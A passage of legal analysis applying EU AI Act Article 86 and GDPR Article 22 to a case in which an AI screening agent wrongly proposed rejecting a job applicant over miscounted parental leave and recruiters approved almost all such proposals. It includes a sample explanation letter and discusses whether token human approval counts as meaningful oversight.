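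Article 86 also gives people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant's loss of a job opportunity because of parental leave should meet these conditions.

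An answer that "other candidates matched the profile better" would not be enough. The chain could write to Holm:

> We use an AI system to check applications against the minimum requirements. It proposed rejecting yours because our records showed 22 months of employment in the past three years, and the job requires 24. A recruiter approved the proposal. The figure was wrong because it left out your parental leave. We have reopened your application.

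The chain can write this letter only because the log contains the figure, its source and the recruiter's decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Holm would therefore be wise to also ask for an explanation under the GDPR, which generally requires an answer within a month.

The applicant has a different argument under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision.

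Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful for a decision not to count as solely automated. The companies in the chain will cite the recruiter's approval of the rejection, but a token approval would not meet that standard. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The judgment did not concern recruitment, but it suggests that a court would look at how much the result depended on the agent.

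Holm has a good case on the evidence. Between 19 and 21 January, recruiters approved 630 of the agent's 633 proposed rejections and caught only three of the 183 that were wrong. The high approval rate alone would prove little, because an accurate system would also produce one. The recruiter in Holm's case spent 41 seconds on a screen that contained an obvious contradiction. If a court concluded that approval had become a formality, Article 22 would apply to all 630 rejections, including the 450 that were correct under the chain's own criteria.
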